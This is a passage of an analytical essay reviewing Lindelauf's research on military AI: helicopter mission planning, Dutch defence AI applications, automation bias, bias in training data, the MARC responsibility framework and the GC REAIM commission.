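The calculation treats the legs as independent, which is a strong assumption when one radar covers several of them. It also leaves out flight time, although the authors say that a route has to balance time against survival. The enemy can also respond by moving its missiles to where they are most likely to intercept a helicopter. The problem then becomes a game between the two sides, which falls within Lindelauf's older expertise in game theory.

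Once it has the route, the software calculates the exact flight path between successive points, which are typically 15 seconds to five minutes apart. This calculation accounts for wind, weight and engine limits, so it needs a model of the helicopter. The air force has detailed models in its flight simulators, but manufacturers usually supply these as black boxes that planners can't easily build into other software. The paper therefore recommends making simpler models.

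They report no trial of the whole system and no comparison with human planners, but they "conjecture" that tests in a simulator could show its value. That is plausible, because methods for the separate steps already exist, though the hard part is likely to be getting reliable detection probabilities. In 2024, terrain analysis for helicopter missions was still a research topic, as a case study at the ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch research partnership on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI.

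Lindelauf also contributed to two literature reviews in 2024. One covers how to plan a drone route that serves several aims at once, a problem the helicopter formula leaves open. In the other, Meerveld and Lindelauf surveyed research on data science in military decision-making to identify its focus and gaps. Such reviews can guide a young research centre, but they don't test a tool on real planners.

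### What the armed forces use

The ministry had a few applications at work by May 2023, when it published its strategy for data science and AI. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027* describes them as small-scale. Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf added further examples a year later. The table sets these beside his own studies:

| Application | Who worked on it | Stage |
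|---|---|---|
| Planning of deployment and maintenance | Air force and navy | Small-scale use by 2023 |
| Image recognition | Army and Marechaussee (military police) | Small-scale use by 2023 |
| Dashboards of reported incidents | Defence safety inspectorate | Small-scale use by 2023 |
| Unmanned ground vehicles for combat | Army robotics unit | Experiments with an infantry platoon in Lithuania |
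| Finding submarines in satellite images | DataLab, part of the ministry's IT command | Investigation |
| Helicopter mission planning | Lindelauf, Monsuur and Voskuijl | Published proposal |
| Privacy and information overload | Lindelauf with Timmermans, and with Horlings and Rietjens | Published conceptual studies |

Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf present the robotics unit, DataLab and a Marechaussee technology team as examples of AI that the ministry was fielding and operating. But much of what they describe is experimental, and they acknowledge that most Dutch defence AI was still in research or development. They used only open sources for their chapter, so they can't rule out secret applications. Both also work at the centre they describe as a major player, which is a reason to give their praise less weight than their facts.

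The 2023 strategy acknowledges several obstacles at the ministry. It was unclear who owned data or was responsible for its quality, and units depended on local analysis platforms. The ministry had too few specialists, and too few senior ones to guide the young recruits. Staff shortages and procurement rules made it hard to turn successful experiments into working products. These obstacles explain better than any lack of algorithms why Lindelauf's 2022 scenario was still some way off.

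In June 2026 a new defence white paper set a goal for unmanned systems to deliver more than half of operational effects within five years, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal*. Drone swarms, which were already in the centre's portfolio, fit this goal well.

The Dutch armed forces still depend on the American company Palantir for some of their most important software, which they use to process information and direct operations. State secretary Derk Boswijk expects to have a European alternative before the end of 2028, according to *Nederlandse leger vervangt over twee jaar Palantir* (Monterie, 2026). The ministry's 2023 strategy had already warned against data becoming trapped in suppliers' products.

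## What does he argue about the responsible use of AI by armed forces?

In 2023, Lindelauf argued that armed forces act irresponsibly if they ignore what AI could do for human decision-makers. This is a good case for investigating AI tools but a weaker case for adopting them, because it includes no measurement of how much they help. In 2025, he argued that responsible use means different things in different military contexts. This gives armed forces a useful way to ask questions about a planned use of AI, but they have to find most of the answers themselves. Herwin Meerveld was the first author of both publications.

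### The case for using AI

Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023), in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, wanted to widen a debate that they thought had become stuck on "killer robots". The other two authors are Eric and Marie Postma. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The ethical debate dwells on lethal autonomous weapons and on the moment when a force attacks a target.
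2. Most military decisions come earlier, in a long planning process.
3. The people who make these decisions are slow and prone to known errors of judgement.
4. AI can help them to decide faster and better.
5. Ignoring AI may therefore increase the risks to soldiers and civilians, which would be irresponsible and unethical.

The authors want tools that stay under human control, and they don't defend autonomous weapons. They write that most people consider these weapons illegal and immoral, which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. Their evidence for the first premise includes Meerveld and Lindelauf's own literature review, in which most studies came from the social sciences and few looked at the higher levels of command.

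The 2023 paper's first premise is less true now, because critics of military AI write about decision support at length. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed the kind of software that Lindelauf wanted people to discuss, including the American Project Maven and systems used in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

### Seven steps before an order

The second premise relies on the military decision-making process, the planning steps from receiving a mission to issuing orders. In the US Army's seven-step version, staff receive the mission, analyse it, develop possible courses of action, analyse each one and compare them. The commander then approves one, and the staff write and distribute the orders.

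Meerveld and colleagues hold that every step of the process is suited to automation. Their examples mostly concern the middle steps. Software could analyse terrain to suggest routes and positions, or help players in a wargame understand how an opponent sees the situation. They give no example specific to approving a plan, the step where human responsibility matters most.

Some of their other examples are much closer to killing than the phrase "decision support" suggests. One is target system analysis, in which analysts study an enemy's forces to find the most vulnerable parts, which normally takes months. Others are choosing the weapon for a target and estimating how many civilians an attack would harm. A human may still give the order, but the software has shaped most of what the human approves if it helped to pick the target and the weapon.

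The authors sort the debate into four quadrants, by whether they are discussing humans or machines and strengths or weaknesses:

| | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Highly complex tasks, at which people outperform machines | Anchoring, as when aviators stick to the first list of battle positions they receive |
| **Machine** | Fast terrain analysis for planning a land operation | Learning from past human decisions, including the bad ones |

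They think the existing debate is almost entirely about machine weakness. Their own paper is also uneven, with only a few lines on human strength. Human strength is probably also the quadrant that has changed the most since 2023, as AI systems have taken on harder tasks.

### Slow and biased humans

For the third premise, the authors point out that staff still make many planning products by hand. This takes time, and time pressure makes errors of judgement more likely. Besides anchoring, they mention groupthink among intelligence analysts. They also want commanders to get through the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) faster than their opponents.

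That last aim is open to dispute. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, report criticism that the OODA loop suits only certain tactical settings, such as combat between aircraft. When forces fight in a city, people at many levels of command decide at the same time, and a bad decision made quickly may be worse than a good one made late. Most of the planning process looks more like fighting in a city than combat between aircraft.

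The claim about bias is better supported. French and Lindsay describe a video game in which players had to decide quickly whether to shoot a person holding either a gun or a harmless object. Players mistook unarmed people for armed ones more often when those people were Black than when they were white, and Black players showed a similar bias. This supports the premise that people under pressure make systematic errors, and it shows why a machine trained on such decisions might make the same ones.

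### Does AI make the decisions better?

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Meerveld and colleagues cite a NATO research group, which found that AI can automate manual tasks, spot patterns in complex data and speed up decisions in general. They add that software can process more information than people can, which may reduce bias, and that automated analysis of competing hypotheses can prevent analysts from favouring the one they already believe. This last claim is optimistic, because someone still has to choose the hypotheses and the evidence.

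The most damaging evidence concerns automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's judgement without checking it. French and Lindsay describe a flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants with an automated aid noticed only 59 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, while those without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the same problems.

These figures don't show that the aid did harm overall, because they leave out the problems it did announce. But they do allow a rough estimate of how good an aid has to be. Suppose that people notice every problem the aid announces and 59 per cent of the rest. If the aid announces a share q of all problems, the share they notice is

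q + 0.59 × (1 − q)

This is higher than 0.97 only if q is above about 0.93. An aid that caught nine problems in ten would therefore leave its users slightly worse off than having no aid. The threshold for a military planning tool could be very different, but a tool that is usually right does not necessarily improve decisions.

The estimate also leaves out the effect of bad advice. In a small NASA simulator study from 1992, an automatic checklist suggested shutting down one engine when the instruments showed that the other was more badly damaged. Three-quarters of the crews using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misidentified as Iraqi rockets, although the soldiers could have vetoed the launches.

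The 2023 paper says that to avoid giving AI systems too much autonomy, leaders should know how a system works, what it bases its decisions on, which tasks suit it and how to handle technical errors. This is the closest the paper comes to addressing automation bias, which it doesn't discuss by name. It calls this knowledge only part of the solution, and Skitka's study suggests that this is correct. Many participants still trusted the aid even though the experimenters had told them that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were fully reliable.

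French and Lindsay also worry about "moral deskilling". They argue that people become good at ethical decisions through practice, so officers who hand such decisions to software, even in part, will be worse at making them when it fails. The 2023 paper does not answer this concern, although it suggests using AI to train personnel, which might offset some of the loss of skill.

Even so, French and Lindsay don't reject AI. They conclude that it is best used to generate options for humans, which is close to what Lindelauf proposed for helicopter missions. The dispute is mostly about how much protection a human choice provides. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026) supports the more worried view, concluding that decision-support systems are active participants in decisions rather than passive tools.

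### Biased data

Meerveld and colleagues concede that AI can never be entirely free of bias, because any system that learns from data needs assumptions to make predictions about cases it hasn't seen, and because the data often come from past human decisions. They also see an opportunity here, since finding bias in the data could show commanders where their own people went wrong.

That works when somebody looks for the bias and knows what the right decision would have been, both of which are rare during an operation. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that the speed, scale and opacity of AI systems are likely to make existing bias worse. A biased model can affect every file in a service, far more than a single prejudiced analyst would handle.

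Bias can also enter after a system is built. In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, Bode and Bhila (2024) look for bias both in the technology and in how people use and rely on it. If they are right, cleaning the training data will fix only part of the problem.

### Would soldiers and civilians be safer?

The conclusion of the 2023 paper is more cautious than its title. The title condemns not using AI, whereas the final sentence condemns ignoring its capabilities and says only that doing so "potentially" increases risks. The argument gives no reason to call a force irresponsible if it tests a planning tool, finds that its officers trust it too much and decides against it, because that force has not ignored AI's capabilities.

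Better planning also does not necessarily lead to fewer deaths. If software cuts target analysis from months to days, a commander can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. Lindelauf and his co-authors take a consequentialist approach, which judges actions by their results, so they would need evidence about which of the two happens, but they offer none.

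The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that the results would be humane. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz describes a panel at a 2024 AI exhibition in Washington whose members promised wars that would be extremely lethal but also precise and humane. Schwarz argues that ethical deliberation requires time and seeing others as people, while AI favours speed and turns people into data. One of Schwarz's examples is estimating civilian harm, which the 2023 paper lists as a promising use of AI.

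Schwarz doesn't name that paper, and much of the essay is about weapons that the paper wouldn't defend. The essay also doesn't compare decisions made with and without AI, and a tired staff officer working without AI may not deliberate much either. But Schwarz identifies something that the four quadrants miss. They compare humans and machines by performance, which doesn't include taking responsibility for a death.

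### Seventy-five contexts

By 2025, Lindelauf had moved from asking whether armed forces should use AI to asking how they could tell whether a particular use is responsible. NATO's principles for responsible use include lawfulness, accountability, explainability and the reduction of bias, but they are too general for an engineer to know what to build. In the policy note *Context is Everything* (May 2025), Meerveld and Lindelauf proposed the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework as a way to apply them. The full academic version, *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain*, followed in October.

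The framework describes a military use of AI on three dimensions:

- **Domain:** land, sea, air, space or cyberspace.
- **Type of operation:** offensive kinetic (using physical force), offensive non-kinetic, defensive kinetic, defensive non-kinetic, or service and support.
- **Phase of conflict:** peace, the "grey zone" between peace and war, or high-intensity warfare.

Multiplying 5 by 5 by 3 gives 75 contexts, and the principles may require something different in each.

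One of the note's cases is a software agent that defends an electricity grid against intruders. It acts by itself, for example by cutting off part of the computer network that an attacker has entered. This is a defensive, non-kinetic cyberspace operation in the grey zone.

Meerveld and Lindelauf therefore argue that the response has to be proportionate, because an excessive one could escalate a dispute or violate another state's sovereignty. They also argue that the agent must stop the intrusion without disrupting civilian services, so the armed forces need to work openly with civilian agencies. Because nobody can approve each action at the speed of a cyberattack, they want people to exercise control earlier, by designing and testing the agent so that its behaviour is predictable and its actions can be traced.

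These are the right topics, but an operator would still need to know how long the agent may disconnect a substation and who is accountable if a hospital loses power. Traceability helps to establish what happened, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, opens with the same point from the American admiral Hyman Rickover, that a person who delegates responsibility still has it.

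The phase of conflict may also be unclear when the agent has to react. An intrusion into a power grid could be routine spying or the start of a war, so the agent's designers can't rely on the framework's distinction between the two.

### Transparency at sea and in space

To show that one principle can have different requirements, Meerveld and Lindelauf compare autonomous underwater vehicles with satellites:

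| | Underwater vehicles | Satellites avoiding collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Noisy, because of currents, salinity and marine life | Fairly predictable orbits, with some uncertainty about debris |
| Time to decide | Often seconds | Hours or days |
| Cost of an error | Lost lives or vessels, or escalation | A lost satellite and debris that endangers others |
| What transparency requires | Confidence levels and explanations an operator can use at once | Traceable calculations and audits before and after a decision |

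The comparison makes the general point well but is less convincing as support for these particular dimensions, because the differences come more from the tasks than from the sea or space. A satellite that watches for missile launches also has to deliver uncertain results quickly, and the results from a vehicle that maps the seabed can wait for an audit. Noise, time pressure and the consequences of errors explain the whole contrast, but none is a dimension of the framework.

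How much the AI decides by itself isn't a dimension either, so a dashboard that warns an engineer about the grid could fall in the same context as an agent that disconnects parts of it. The omission is odd, since two authors had insisted in 2023 on separating decision support from autonomous systems.

They admit that the boundaries between contexts blur. Many real missions are partly physical and partly digital, or fall in ambiguous zones of conflict, and the line between offence and defence isn't always clear. When a mission belongs to more than one context, they combine the contexts. This is sensible but loses some of the simplicity, because 75 contexts make 2,775 possible pairs. The note also has no rule for a mission in which two contexts have conflicting requirements.

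The note doesn't place either of its other two cases, deepfake detection and drone swarms, on all three dimensions. The deepfake case covers only defence. Making a deepfake to divide an enemy group, as in Lindelauf's country "X" scenario, would be an offensive non-kinetic operation and a harder test of the framework.

Drone swarms could give soldiers a better picture of a city, but they also place "unduly high cognitive demands" on the people who supervise them. This complicates the 2023 argument, because AI can add to the mental burden it was supposed to relieve.

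### An incident database and a dialogue

The note proposes two policies. Under the first, armed forces would record AI failures in a database, as the aviation industry does with incidents. A standard classification would separate minor errors, such as a misread sensor, from serious ones, such as an autonomous weapon firing by mistake. Planners could then look up what had gone wrong in similar contexts, and trainers could build exercises from real failures.

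This is the more promising proposal, because it would produce the evidence that the 2023 paper lacked. A record of cases in which officers followed bad advice would show how serious automation bias is in practice. The obstacle is secrecy, because armed forces would normally classify such failures. The authors want to work with universities, companies and international defence bodies, but they don't explain how forces would share this information. They also recommend mandatory reporting like that in the European Union's AI Act, but the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so a defence ministry would have to accept such a duty voluntarily.

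Under the second proposal, military operators, planners, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers would discuss each context using an existing method called guidance ethics. They would first analyse the case, including its position in the framework, then identify the values at stake and agree on possible courses of action. These would go into an online repository, and later groups could revise them.

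Most of the framework's content would have to come from these discussions, so it matters who takes part. Civilians who might lose their electricity or live under a drone swarm aren't named on the list, though they may fall under "other relevant actors". They should be named explicitly, because their safety is a main reason for using AI.

### The Global Commission

Meerveld and Lindelauf wrote their note for a series by experts of GC REAIM, the global commission that Lindelauf joined in 2024. Britain's foreign ministry funded the series, and the experts chose their own topics. The notes don't represent the views of the commission as a whole.

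The Commission's conclusions aren't Lindelauf's. GC REAIM's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), lists a chair and 17 commissioners, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. Lindelauf is listed separately, in the expert advisory group. That group also includes Ingvild Bode, whose work on bias challenges some of his optimism, which is another reason not to read the report as any single adviser's position.

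The report's central idea is "responsibility by design". GC REAIM uses this term to mean that developers and armed forces must build ethical and legal compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development and maintain it for as long as the system exists. The report also calls for context-specific approaches to design, testing and use. This matches the MARC framework, but it doesn't prove that Lindelauf influenced the text, since others also argue that context matters.

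The two approaches could work together. A developer usually builds a system before knowing every context in which soldiers will use it. The framework could help a ministry specify the contexts for which it has approved a system and require a new assessment before anyone uses the system in another context.

Commissioners and experts took part in the February 2026 REAIM summit, but their participation is not evidence that governments accepted the report's recommendations, let alone the MARC framework.

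Lindelauf's own recent views are harder to establish, because it isn't clear which points he made in a November 2026 podcast with the technology analyst Paul Verhagen. De Cuijper's summary of the podcast cites "experts" who consider the Dutch armed forces ahead in adopting AI. She also reports that Europe has enough expertise for a larger role in military AI, but that its dependence on American technology remains a weakness. This dependence matters for Lindelauf's earlier proposals, because a ministry can trace and explain the decisions of a foreign supplier's software only as far as the supplier allows.
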